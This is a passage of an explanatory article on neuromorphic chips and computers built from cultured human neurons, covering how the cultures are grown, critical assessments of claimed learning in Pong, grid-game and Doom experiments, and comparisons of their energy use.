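*Reconsidering the energy efficiency of spiking neural networks* (Yan, Bai and Wong, 2024) gives a more complete version of this calculation for several memory designs. For VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, running for six time steps, more than 93% of neurons had to be silent for spikes to save energy on most of the designs. Loihi 2's graded spikes avoid some of the repeated fetches, but the chip then has to multiply.

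NeuroBench, a set of tests that Yik and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to make results in this field comparable. One part counts an algorithm's operations and memory use on any hardware, and the other measures the speed, energy use and accuracy of complete machines. Only the second part can show whether one machine uses less energy than another, because an operation count, like the SpikingBrain estimate, does not measure the energy a machine actually uses.

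### What the chips might be good for

Intel's Davies told ZDNET in 2024 that neuromorphic hardware is "never going to replace GPUs" or other deep learning accelerators for workloads that already run well on them. Craig Vineyard, who leads the Hala Point work at Sandia, has a similar view and would give neuromorphic machines some of a supercomputer's subsidiary tasks.

Advocates reply that the field hasn't yet been fairly tested. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Nature, 2025), Kudithipudi and colleagues call for larger systems and better shared software, and see particular promise where size, weight and power are tightly limited. Aimone says small hardware has long forced researchers to think about small algorithms. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of impressive results, but it gives little reason to expect them at a larger scale. In *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?*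 (Ward-Foxton, 2023), Davies says that training methods and software also need work.

Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic engineers should stop competing on the efficiency of multiplication, which the chip industry is already improving aggressively. He thinks they should instead work on cheap, dense memory beside the processor and on machines that keep learning after deployment. That seems right, given how much of the energy goes into moving weights.

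Commercial use is still limited. BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, says it is shipping its AKD1500 chip in production quantities for defence and wearable devices, although the chip is still going through industrial and military qualification. The company doesn't name its customers. It says the chip draws less than 300 milliwatts. Ericsson has experimented with Loihi 2 for telecom networks, and Davies said in April 2024 that Intel was at most a couple of years from commercialising the technology. Investors are still funding the general idea. Unconventional AI, a start-up that wants to build AI computers as efficient as a brain, raised $475 million in December 2025, before it had a product.

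## How does a device made with living neurons compute?

A neuromorphic chip imitates neurons with circuits that engineers can program. A living-neuron hybrid uses real neurons, so engineers don't have to model the synapses, but they can't directly set the synapses' strengths.

### Growing the neurons

The neurons are grown from a donor's blood or skin cells, not taken from a brain. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that a small sample is enough. Technicians isolate suitable cells and turn them into stem cells, which can keep dividing and can develop into almost any type of cell. Patel and colleagues date this technique to 2006, about three decades after the first electrode arrays for cultured neurons.

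In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) describe in full how they prepared the cultures they ran on the CL1. Chemicals that block certain growth signals steer the stem cells to become neurons of the cortex or of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. After 30 to 40 days, technicians freeze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen. When they need a culture, they thaw a batch, check that over 90% of the cells are alive and put 200,000 of them in a tiny drop on an array of 60 electrodes, which is coated to help the cells stick. Some cultures also get a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain.

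The neurons then grow axons and form synapses by themselves, so no two cultures have the same wiring. They need about 60 days on the array before experiments can start. During that time, an incubator keeps them at 37°C, and three times a week technicians replace half of the medium, the fluid that feeds the cells.

The electrodes sit outside the cells and pick up the small change in voltage when a nearby neuron fires. To stimulate the culture, an electrode pushes current one way and then the other, because a leftover charge could damage both the electrode and the cells. With 60 electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or about one for every 3,300, most of the activity goes unrecorded.

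### Flat cultures and organoids

In a flat culture like these, the cells lie in a thin layer close to the electrodes and the medium. The alternative is an organoid, a three-dimensional cluster of cells grown from stem cells. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues describe the organoids used by their Swiss company, FinalSpark, in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024). These organoids are about half a millimetre across, take 12 weeks to mature and contain several kinds of brain cell. This makes them more like brain tissue than a flat culture is, but not clearly better at computing.

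An organoid normally has no blood vessels, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface while the cells on the way use it up. In a sphere of radius R whose cells consume oxygen at a steady rate q, the concentration at the centre is lower than at the surface by:

qR² / 6D

D measures how easily oxygen diffuses through the tissue. Doubling the organoid's radius quadruples the drop in oxygen, and if the organoid grows too large, the cells in the middle die. FinalSpark puts its organoids on a porous membrane with medium flowing underneath. Only a thin film of fluid separates the top of each organoid from the air, which should help oxygen get in.

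The inner cells are also hard to reach with electrodes. FinalSpark places eight electrodes under each organoid. If they can detect neurons up to 100 micrometres above them, they cover at most about a tenth of the volume of a sphere the size of the organoid.

Organoids can live for years, but they may not stay useful that long. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that their quality usually falls after three or four months, although one laboratory kept some alive for five years. Organoids on FinalSpark's electrodes can last more than 100 days.

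### Encoder, biology and decoder

Besides having connections that nobody can set, a culture is hard to train because, as Jordan and colleagues point out, the rule that turns its inputs into outputs is unknown and keeps changing. Zhou's group therefore treats the culture as one unknown function between two known ones, the encoder that produces the pulses and the decoder that interprets the spikes:

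output = decoder(biology(encoder(input)))

A further rule describes how the culture changes:

next biology = g(current biology, feedback)

Nobody knows what g is, so the experimenter chooses the feedback and hopes it changes the culture in a useful way. The culture also changes without stimulation. In these experiments, the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rules stay fixed during a trial, so any lasting improvement has to come from the cells.

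### One cycle

The task is to steer a simulated creature to food on a grid of six squares by six. A sensor reports −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest ahead and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The encoder converts this value, x, into a stimulation rate between 4 and 40 pulses per second (Hz):

rate = 4 + (40 − 4) × (x + 1)/2

A value of −1 becomes a pulse rate of 4 Hz, 0 becomes 22 Hz and 1 becomes 40 Hz. When the food is straight ahead, the value is 0. At two seconds per step, which was one of the timings that worked well, the culture receives 44 pulses. Each pulse goes to every electrode in a central region at once.

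Meanwhile, the CL1 counts spikes in three other regions, which stand for turning left, moving forward and turning right. Some parts of a culture are always busier than others, so the decoder divides each count by that region's normal activity. With made-up numbers:

| Region | Spikes counted | Normal count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Move forward | 45 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Turn right | 22 | 20 | 1.1 |

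The forward region has the highest ratio, so the creature moves forward. The three regions are equally far from the central one, and the encoder's signal contains no information about which region to activate. To do well, the cells must respond to different rates with activity in different regions.

The smell is now stronger, which counts as a success, so the CL1 delivers five short bursts of pulses at 100 Hz to the central region and the three action regions. If the smell had stayed the same or weakened, or the creature had hit a wall, the CL1 would have stimulated randomly chosen electrodes at irregular intervals. Feedback lasts twice as long as the step, so the whole cycle takes six seconds.

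Turning on the spot presumably doesn't change the strength of the smell. If so, even a correct turn brings random stimulation, which might be why the cultures improved mainly by moving forward at better moments.

Learning depends heavily on the choice of encoder. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength, length and timing, and only 12 gave consistent learning.

### Why would random stimulation teach a neuron anything?

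A culture of neurons has no hunger or pain, so it isn't obvious what could serve as a reward. The usual answer comes from DishBrain, the Cortical Labs system that played the video game Pong. Its neurons received predictable stimulation when they hit the ball and random stimulation when they missed (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022).

The reasoning behind this is the free-energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who worked on DishBrain. According to Friston, living systems act to keep their sensory inputs predictable. The surprise of an input is −log p, where p is the probability the system gave it, which is the same formula as the training error of a language model. Calculating surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of the input, so the theory uses a quantity that can't be lower than the surprise:

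free energy = surprise + error in the system's beliefs about the causes

A system can lower its free energy by improving its predictions or by acting to make its inputs easier to predict. In Zhou's random feedback, each electrode is active with a probability of one third. Even a culture that had learned this probability perfectly would face an average surprise of 0.64 per electrode, or 6.4 for ten electrodes, and the irregular timing would add more. The bursts after a success are always the same, so the culture can learn to predict them with almost no surprise. If the culture minimises surprise, it should come to favour the actions that produce the bursts.

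The argument is elegant but has large gaps. Silence is also perfectly predictable, so the theory doesn't explain why bursts should work better than no stimulation. Critics of the free-energy principle have long asked why animals don't sit in a dark room. The theory also doesn't specify which synapses should change.

A simpler explanation may be that the bursts reinforce whichever connections were just active, while random pulses disturb them. Neuroscientists have long used rapid bursts to strengthen synapses. The two kinds of feedback differ in rate and number of active electrodes as well as in predictability, so better performance with this scheme doesn't show that the cells are minimising surprise.

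*In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* describes an older method that doesn't use predictions. In 2001, Shimon Marom's group kept stimulating a culture until it gave the response they wanted, then stopped. The stimulation drives changes in the network, and stopping it preserves the state that produced the right response.

There is better evidence that feedback can change connections at all. *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* describes a system that detected spikes and responded in under a millisecond. Depending on the feedback, the estimated connections between neurons became stronger or weaker. But changing a few chosen connections is much easier than finding the changes that a task requires. Feedback after a wrong move also reaches all the action regions, whichever connection caused the error, a weakness it shares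 with three-factor rules on neuromorphic chips.

### Training only the readout

In reservoir computing, researchers send a signal into the culture of neurons, record its response and train an ordinary program, called the readout, to interpret that response. This avoids the problem of teaching the culture itself. The culture is useful if its response makes the answer easier for the readout to find.

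Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and the readout has to report whether exactly one of them is on. No weighted sum of A and B can equal 1 in those cases and 0 in the others. But if some neuron fires only when both inputs are on, its output is A × B, and the readout can use:

A + B − 2AB

This gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. A culture contains many such mixtures of its inputs without anyone designing them. Its activity also takes time to fade, so its response to one pulse depends on earlier pulses. This helps with speech and other signals that change over time.

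Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, used this approach on FinalSpark's platform. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over Braille letters, and software converted the readings into pulses for an organoid's eight electrodes. A trained classifier then identified the letter from eight spike counts, with 61% accuracy for one organoid and 83% for three together.

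The problem with such results is that the pulses already contained the information, so a classifier might do as well by reading them directly, without an organoid. Liu and colleagues made that comparison and report that three organoids performed better than direct reading with noise added to the signal. This result is more relevant than the accuracy alone.

A trained readout can also go out of date as the culture changes. If the readout does all the learning, the device doesn't use the cells' own ability to learn, which is much of the reason for using living cells.

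### The machines in use

Cortical Labs' CL1 combines an electrode array, a computer and life support in one box. DatacenterDynamics' *Australian startup Cortical Labs unveils world's first commercial biological computer* gives a price of about $35,000, and customers can also rent access over the internet. In Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Kagan says the unit has waste filtration, temperature control, gas mixing and pumps. In practice it isn't always self-contained, since Zhou's group used the built-in pump for only one of four sets of experiments and changed the medium by hand every day in the others.

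Cortical Labs says the CL1 keeps neurons alive for up to six months. When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost. Its replacement has to mature for about two months and then learn from scratch.

FinalSpark's Neuroplatform is a shared laboratory that researchers control remotely. It holds 16 organoids on four arrays, with pumps that supply medium day and night and cameras for spotting dying cells or bubbles. Researchers can also use ultraviolet light to release chemicals such as dopamine, possibly as another kind of feedback. Replacing an organoid takes about an hour. By 2024, the company had used over 1,000 organoids in three years.

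The largest deployment publicly launched in Singapore so far is a rack of 20 CL1 units at the National University of Singapore. The university's medical school showed it to guests on 6 August with Cortical Labs and DayOne, a data-centre operator (NUS Medicine, 2026). Cortical Labs also has a site in Melbourne, planned for 120 units according to The Business Times' *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne*. Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* reports that the Singapore project could grow to 1,000 units, depending on performance and regulation.

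Reports differ on how many neurons the rack contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, or 800,000 per unit, and Scientific American says a unit can house about 800,000. But RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* quotes The Straits Times as giving at least 200,000 per unit, and TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* gives about 200,000.

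The lower figure is better supported because it matches the number of neurons Zhou's group plated on each array. The higher one probably comes from DishBrain, which DatacenterDynamics says had 800,000 neurons, though it might instead be the most a CL1 can hold. At 200,000 per unit, the rack has about 4 million neurons. Some cells die after plating, so fewer may be alive.

Each of the 20 units in the rack has its own culture, and no synapses connect one unit to another, so the neurons don't form one large network. Software could pass signals between units, but only through the same few electrodes, encoders and decoders. NUS Medicine promises AI capacity with "significantly lower power intensity", but its announcement includes no measurements of energy use or performance. The partners have published no benchmark for the rack, so there is no evidence yet that 20 units together can do anything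 that one can't.

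## What have living neurons been shown to learn?

Researchers have been trying to teach simple tasks to cultures of neurons since at least 2001. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* (2011) loosely defines learning as a change in behaviour that brings increasing success at a task set in advance. A living-neuron hybrid also contains software that may be learning, so a rising score doesn't prove that the cells improved. To show that they did, researchers mainly use ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributed.

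### One response, a level flight and a game of Pong

Shahaf and Marom introduced the method of stimulating a culture until it responds correctly, then stopping, in *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (2001). They wanted rat neurons to give a particular response about 50 milliseconds after each pulse, so they sent a pulse every one to three seconds and paused for five minutes whenever the response appeared. Over repeated cycles, the culture needed fewer pulses before it responded correctly, and eventually the pulse produced the response directly. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* points out that this learning is general, because the wiring starts out random and the experimenter can choose which neurons receive the pulse and which should respond.

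The method was hard to reproduce. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010), in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, repeated the protocol and found that it failed in some experiments, although the response improved significantly on average. The training always changed the connections between neurons much more than random stimulation or no stimulation did, even when it didn't produce the desired response.

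A better-known demonstration came from Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida in 2004. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, describes it as 25,000 rat neurons learning to fly a simulated F-22 fighter. The neurons only had to keep the plane straight and level, which a basic autopilot can do by correcting pitch and roll in proportion to the error. In DeMarse's system, the strength of the neurons' responses set the size of those corrections, and software used rapid stimulation to adjust the responses. The goal and the rule for what to change were therefore in the software. Without a comparison against cultures that received the same stimulation at the wrong moments, level flight is weak evidence of what the cells learned by themselves.

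DishBrain, which Cortical Labs published in 2022, came closer to testing the cells. It used neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which regions of the culture were busier. Neither rule changed during play, so the software wasn't learning. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* gives these approximate results:

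| Measure | Controls that couldn't learn | Cultures after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Balls missed without a single hit | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| Average hits per rally | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Rallies with at least three hits | 4–10% | 10–12% |

If the chance of returning each ball is p, the average number of hits before a miss is:

average hits = p / (1 − p)

An average of 0.8 hits per rally means that the cultures returned about 44% of balls, and an average of 1.05 means about 51%, so learning let them return roughly seven more balls in every hundred. The differences were statistically significant, and further experiments showed that learning depended on the feedback. But Cognitive Wonderland notes that the cells only had to move the paddle towards the side that the electrodes indicated, which a programmer could write as a single "if" statement. The ball also seems to move more slowly than the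 paddle, so following that rule might give perfect play. Long rallies like those in Cortical Labs' videos were rare. Most of the later argument about DishBrain concerned the word "sentience" in the paper's title, not these modest scores.

### Organoids that recognise voices and balance a pole

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2023) at Indiana University Bloomington used an organoid as the reservoir in a system called Brainoware. They converted recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses, and a trained readout identified the speaker from the organoid's activity. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% over two days of training. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

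Much of that accuracy comes from the readout, which the researchers trained with conventional software. The best evidence for a change in the tissue is that accuracy stopped improving when they gave the organoid a drug that blocks plasticity. But the drug interferes with many processes in a cell, so its other effects may have contributed to the result. The organoid also received no signal about whether an answer was right. At most, repeated exposure made its responses to different voices easier to tell apart, which is useful but different from learning to reach a goal.

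Robbins and colleagues (2026) gave mouse organoids the goal of balancing a pole hinged on top of a simulated cart by moving the cart left and right. Between attempts, software either sent rapid bursts of stimulation to neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning program, sent them to neurons chosen at random, or sent none. The program based its choices on what had worked before. Most organoids balanced the pole better when the program chose the neurons than under the other two conditions.

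The random bursts are a strong control because they show that extra stimulation alone doesn't explain the improvement. A reader of Cognitive Wonderland who works in the field also praises the separation of training from play. In the Pong experiment, the cells received stimulation during play, which could have moved the paddle directly by exciting nearby neurons.

The main weakness is that the software did part of the learning. It recorded which bursts had helped and searched for better ones, while the tissue changed in response. Even if those changes lasted, they wouldn't by themselves show that the organoid had learned the task. The experiment shows that software can find stimulation that improves an organoid's control, but not how much the organoid could learn from success and failure alone.

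### 4,000 hours on a grid

The largest experiment so far, published by Zhou and colleagues in May 2026, used 26 cultures and over 4,000 hours of real-time play in a grid game. Only the cells could adapt during a trial.

The researchers first tried the 1,296 combinations of settings on 16 of the cultures, with 30 moves per trial. They then tried the 64 most promising combinations four times each with the other ten cultures. Five of these played 150 moves without a break. The other five played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes' rest between episodes, and did better.

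To test whether the cells responded to the signal, the researchers calculated how often the creature's action agreed with the correct one: turn left if the smell is strongest on the left, move forward if it is strongest ahead, and otherwise turn right. Someone choosing evenly at random would agree a third of the time. These are the figures for the five-episode game:

| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
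|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Best 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Worst 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fluid without cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best 1% with wrong decoders | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The main result is this group's rise from 0.39 to 0.53, nearly all of which came in the last of five episodes.

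The trials without cells used the same settings on the same kind of array, so they show that the electronics can't play by themselves. They also reveal a problem with using a third as the chance level, because fixed habits can raise or lower agreement a lot. A creature that only turned right would spin on the spot, with the smell to its right or behind it about half the time, so it would score around 0.5 without using the signal. One that only moved forward would soon be stuck against a wall and score close to zero, which might be what happened without cells. Shuffling the order of each culture's actions would be a useful extra control, since it would show how much of the score came from such habits.

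The "wrong decoder" control sounds more convincing than it is. The researchers took the recordings of the best trials and reassigned the three regions of the culture to different actions. There are six possible assignments, including the true one. On any given move, the busiest region is paired with the correct action in exactly two of them, so the six scores always add up to 2. The average for the five wrong assignments must therefore be:

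(2 − true score) / 5

For the last episode this gives (2 − 0.528)/5 = 0.294, the published average. This control falls whenever the true score rises, whatever the reason, so the average adds no independent evidence of learning.

In one wrong assignment, the researchers swapped left and right but kept forward the same, and about two thirds of the improvement remained. The cultures had mostly become better at moving forward at the right time, and there is much less evidence that they learned to tell left from right.

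### Could the improvement come from choosing the winners?

Zhou and colleagues selected the best 1% after seeing the results. The published fractions are consistent with 392 moves per episode, or only about 13 runs of 30 moves.

Selecting the best-performing cultures can create an appearance of learning, because cultures change even without stimulation. If a thousand of them drifted at random, some would happen to drift towards the correct responses and others away from them. If you then sorted them by score, the best would tend to have improved and the worst to have got worse. In the table, too, the best group rises and the worst group falls.

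Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall in the worst group as adaptation that didn't suit the task. They also report that the best and worst groups improved at significantly different rates. But both groups were selected by performance, so we would expect random drift to produce a difference too. The average over every run would be a better test, because drift should mostly cancel out.

An even better test would be to fix the settings in advance and try them on new cultures. The researchers say they applied the best settings to different cultures in later sessions and saw learning again. This makes pure luck less likely, but they don't give separate figures for those sessions. The two-minute rest between trials was also no longer than the rest between episodes, so the after-effects of one group of settings could have influenced the next.

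### How good was the competition?

The researchers compared the cultures with a small deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The network had one hidden layer of eight units and played the same number of moves as the cultures. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best networks in the continuous game and 1.25 times as much in the five-episode game. The best cultures scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that replayed recordings of spontaneous activity.

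The selection was roughly even-handed, because the researchers tried about 9,500 configurations of the network and compared the same top percentage on each side. But they handicapped the network by letting it use each experience only once, to match the cultures. Deep Q-networks usually store their experiences and learn from each one many times. This rule is reasonable for measuring how much a learner gets from a single pass through its experience, but the comparison doesn't show that cultures learn faster than good software.

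The task is also much too small to need a neural network. It has three possible signals and three possible actions, so a program could keep a table of nine numbers and raise or lower one after each move. Zhou and colleagues left out table-based methods, arguing that such methods don't capture the complex dynamics of biological and artificial networks. That may be true, but a table is the obvious way to find out how quickly anything could learn this task.

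With up to 1,000 episodes instead of five, the Q-network reached about 0.75 of the maximum score. It needed at least 20 episodes to match what the cultures achieved in five. The cultures seemed to be still improving when the experiment ended, so nobody knows how much better they would have become. A longer experiment would be a fairly cheap way to find out, and would show whether the jump in the fifth episode was the start of a lasting improvement or just chance.

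All the researchers work for Cortical Labs, which sells the CL1, or for the Honda Research Institute in Germany. This makes it more important for an independent laboratory to repeat the work, especially since the paper came out before the data and code did. The researchers' affiliations don't make the results wrong, and they deserve credit for publishing the details that make these criticisms possible.

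### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered about, fired at enemies and died often. Kagan, quoted in Scientific American, called what the neurons did "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". Unlike in Pong or the grid game, the software that sent signals to the neurons and the software that read their activity were also learning.

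Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system. A neural network, the encoder, converts the game's screen and the distances to nearby objects into stimulation, which reaches the culture through eight channels. A decoder turns spikes from seven regions into actions such as turning, moving and shooting. A standard reinforcement-learning method trains both to increase the game's reward. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 itself "performs NO computation". The device delivers the pulses and returns the spike counts, while the game and all the training run on another computer.

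Such a system could improve without the cells learning anything. Suppose stimulating one corner of the culture always makes the neurons there fire. The encoder could learn to stimulate that corner whenever an enemy appears on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left whenever that corner fires. The culture would then only relay a rather noisy signal from the encoder to the decoder. Cognitive Wonderland compares the culture to a bad game controller with eight buttons for seven actions.

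Cole saw a related danger that the decoder might ignore the cells. He wrote that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it learns to choose actions by itself. He noticed this with a more complex decoder while testing on a simulator's random spikes, and thought real cells might behave differently. He prefers a simpler decoder that scores each action with a weighted sum of the spike counts and no added constant, so if every count is zero, every action scores zero and the decoder has no preference.

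Cole also included two ablations, which replace the spike counts with either zeros or random numbers. According to his documentation, learning occurs with real spikes but stops completely in both ablations, though he gives no figures.

Even if these results are right, they only show that the decoder depends on the spikes. Unplugging a player's controller would also ruin the score, even though the controller hasn't learned to play. To test whether the cells learned, one would have to stop both the encoder and decoder from changing and see whether the score still rose. Cole says that rewards kept improving after he froze the encoder. But the decoder could explain the improvement if it was still training, and again there are no figures.

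Scientific American also reports that the hybrid did better than the learning algorithm on its own, but the importance of this result depends on what "on its own" means. If the algorithm still had to act through the decoder, removing the spikes would severely impair it, so beating it would prove very little. A fair test would compare the hybrid with the same algorithm connected directly to the game's controls. Cognitive Wonderland found no sign that anyone had made this comparison and suspects that the algorithm would play better without the cells.

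### What the 601 runs measured

Buntz, a journalist at R&D World, tried Cole's ablations. He had no living neurons to use, so he ran the system in software alone, 451 times on an H100 and 150 times on a MacBook. He counted an episode as a breakthrough if its reward was above −600; the lowest possible reward was −1,000.

| Input to the decoder (H100) | Breakthroughs | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Intact" signal | 27% | −100 |
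| Random numbers | 7% | −330 |
| Zeros | 8% | −380 |

The agent never killed anything in any condition, so improvement meant surviving longer. Buntz concluded that the structure of the signal mattered and that the decoder was not playing the game by itself. He added that a test without cells can't show that living neurons learn.

If there were no neurons, the "intact" signal was probably random spikes. According to Cortical Labs' guide to its programming tools, the simulator generates random data by default, or replays a recording if the user supplies one. An early version of the simulator drew its default spikes from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Neither the random data nor a recording depends on what the encoder does. A later guide describes how users can add a source that responds to stimulation, but they have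 to write or supply it themselves. Buntz doesn't mention doing this, and Cole's notes describe the simulator's spikes as random.

If so, Buntz compared one kind of noise with another, and neither carried any information about the game. The gap between 27% and 7% might then come from differences in the statistics of the noise. The simulator produces whole numbers of spikes, while Cole's random ablation produces fractions between 0 and 1. This changes how strongly the decoder prefers one action over another and how often it switches, which could easily affect how long a character survives.

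Luck may also have played a part. The 451 H100 "runs" were episodes from only 15 random seeds, with about ten episodes for each seed in each condition. Episodes from the same seed belong to the same training run, so they aren't independent, and each percentage depends on about 15 short training runs. Buntz found that some seeds improved quickly while others made no progress.

Buntz found a fourfold difference between "intact" and "ablated" signals in a system with no cells, so a similar difference in a system with cells wouldn't by itself show that the cells had learned anything. The replacement signal in an ablation should match the original as closely as possible in everything except the feature being tested. For Doom, a good choice would be spikes recorded from the same culture during a different game, which would have realistic statistics but no connection to the current game.

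### When has the tissue itself learned?

Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, point out that improvements are hard to explain when the software and the tissue are both adapting. They reserve their term "biological-hybrid intelligence" for systems in which both sides measurably adapt because of their interaction, so a system in which only the software adapts doesn't qualify, even if it plays well.

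To support the narrower claim that the tissue has learned, an experiment should show that performance improves while the software stays fixed. The improvement should also depend on how the feedback responds to the culture's actions. The cleanest way to check this is to give a second culture the same stimulation as the first, regardless of what the second one does. If both improve equally, the stimulation has changed the cells without teaching them the task. Blocking plasticity should prevent the improvement. Testing the trained culture again some hours later should show whether any of its improvement lasted.

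No experiment described here has published figures showing that it passes all of these tests. Shahaf and Marom's result is among the most convincing because the target was very simple and another group reproduced it, though not reliably. DishBrain adds evidence that feedback can slightly improve a culture's play when the software is fixed. Zhou and colleagues' best runs may show a larger effect, but only if it holds when the best runs aren't picked afterwards. The Doom experiment has shown that signals can pass from a game through living cells and back, but the cells' part in learning to play remains unknown.

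Cultured neurons probably can learn, in the modest sense that feedback can push their responses towards a target experimenters chose in advance. This works in some cultures but not others, and the targets have been very simple. A few lines of code could follow the ball in Pong, steer the creature to its food or balance the pole. Nobody has yet shown a culture with fixed software around it learning a task that would be difficult for a very small program.

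## Which route does more with less energy, data and time?

Modest learning could still be useful if it took little energy, data or time. On its website, Cortical Labs claims that its neurons need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". Checking that claim means comparing the neurons with a GPU or a neuromorphic chip, but none of the usual units of comparison suits all three routes.

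### Why FLOP, neurons and watts all fail

FLOP per joule works well for comparing GPUs, but neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Counting every spike that reaches a synapse as one multiplication and one addition would be a simplification, because a synapse often releases no chemical at all when a spike arrives. When it does, the effect depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing, and the event may change the synapse's strength.

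The brain's estimated efficiency advantage over a chip depends largely on how its activity is converted into FLOP. If each of its 150 trillion synapses receives one spike per second, and each spike counts as 2 FLOP, the brain does 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 20 watts. That makes it about 11 times as efficient as an H100 at its theoretical peak. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would make it about 36,000 times as efficient. They reject the comparison because neurons compute through analogue and chemical processes that nobody can yet describe exactly.

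A GPU has no fixed number of artificial neurons to count, because it uses the same circuits for one after another.

Any machine's power can be measured in watts, but this is only the rate at which it uses energy. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) compares a full rack of CL1s, which uses 800 to 1,000 watts, with some AI racks that use more than 100 kilowatts. Such an AI rack can serve a language model to thousands of people, while the best published result from a CL1 is playing a very simple game.

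It is more useful to ask how much energy a machine needs to finish a given task to a given standard. In the grid game, the best cultures played 150 moves. At six seconds per move, plus four rests of two minutes, that takes 23 minutes:

1,380 seconds × 22.7 watts ≈ 31,000 joules

The small Q-network needed at least four times as many moves to match them. A laptop drawing 20 watts could probably run all 600 in about a second, using about 20 joules. Even if it took 100 seconds, it would use about a fifteenth of the CL1's energy.

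### Power per neuron

The 22.7 watts is the median of 96,186 readings that Zhou and colleagues took on 67 CL1 units over two days. Four fifths of the readings were between 18.0 and 23.8 watts. The table uses the better-supported count of 200,000 neurons per CL1. The only power figure for Hala Point is Intel's stated maximum.

| System | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 | 22.7 W | 200,000 | 113 microwatts |
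| Hala Point | 2,600 W | 1.15 billion | 2.3 microwatts |
| Human brain | 20 W | 86 billion | 0.23 nanowatts |

A CL1 uses roughly 500,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain, and 50 times as much as Hala Point, whose neurons are much simpler.

Nearly all of that power goes to the equipment around the cells. If cultured neurons use as much as the average neuron in a brain, 200,000 need about 47 microwatts. Cortical neurons may use more than average, but even if the cortex's 16 billion neurons consumed the brain's entire 20 watts, 200,000 would need a quarter of a milliwatt. The rest of the CL1's power runs the heating, pumps, amplifiers and computer, although Zhou and colleagues don't give a breakdown. The whole machine draws about as much power as two LED bulbs. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* reports that Cortical Labs' founder, Hon Weng Chong,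 says the CL1 needs less energy than a handheld calculator, which may be true of the cells alone.

A larger culture could share this equipment. If the equipment uses a fixed power F, each neuron uses p and there are N neurons, then:

power per neuron = F/N + p

If the equipment uses 22.7 watts, a culture would need 10 million neurons to match Hala Point's power use per neuron. It would need about 98 billion, more than a human brain contains, before the cells used as much power as the equipment. The equipment's power use would also rise with a larger culture, because thick tissue needs something to replace blood vessels. The culture would need more electrodes too. Otherwise, the added neurons would lower the power use per neuron but give the computer no more information.

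Putting CL1s in a rack doesn't seem to save power yet. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* lists a 30-unit rack at 850 to 1,000 watts, or 28 to 33 watts per unit, which is more than the measured median for a single unit.

### Why the brain's 20 watts don't carry over to a dish

Arguments for living computers often start with the brain's efficiency. Tian-Ming Fu's team at Princeton grew tens of thousands of neurons around a three-dimensional mesh of electrodes. Fu told Aaj Tak (2026), an Indian news outlet, that the brain uses about a millionth of the energy that AI systems use for similar work.

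The brain's 20 watts exclude the heart, lungs and everything else that keeps it alive, while the CL1's figure includes the equipment that keeps its neurons alive. A fairer comparison is with a whole resting person, who uses about 100 watts. That is still only about 1.2 nanowatts per brain neuron.

The larger problem is that a brain's efficiency depends on what it achieves with its energy, and therefore on how its neurons are connected. Neurons wired at random could use the same energy per spike and still accomplish nothing useful. Patel and colleagues note that cultures don't fully reproduce the brain's organisation into specialised regions and levels.

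### Who learns more from less?

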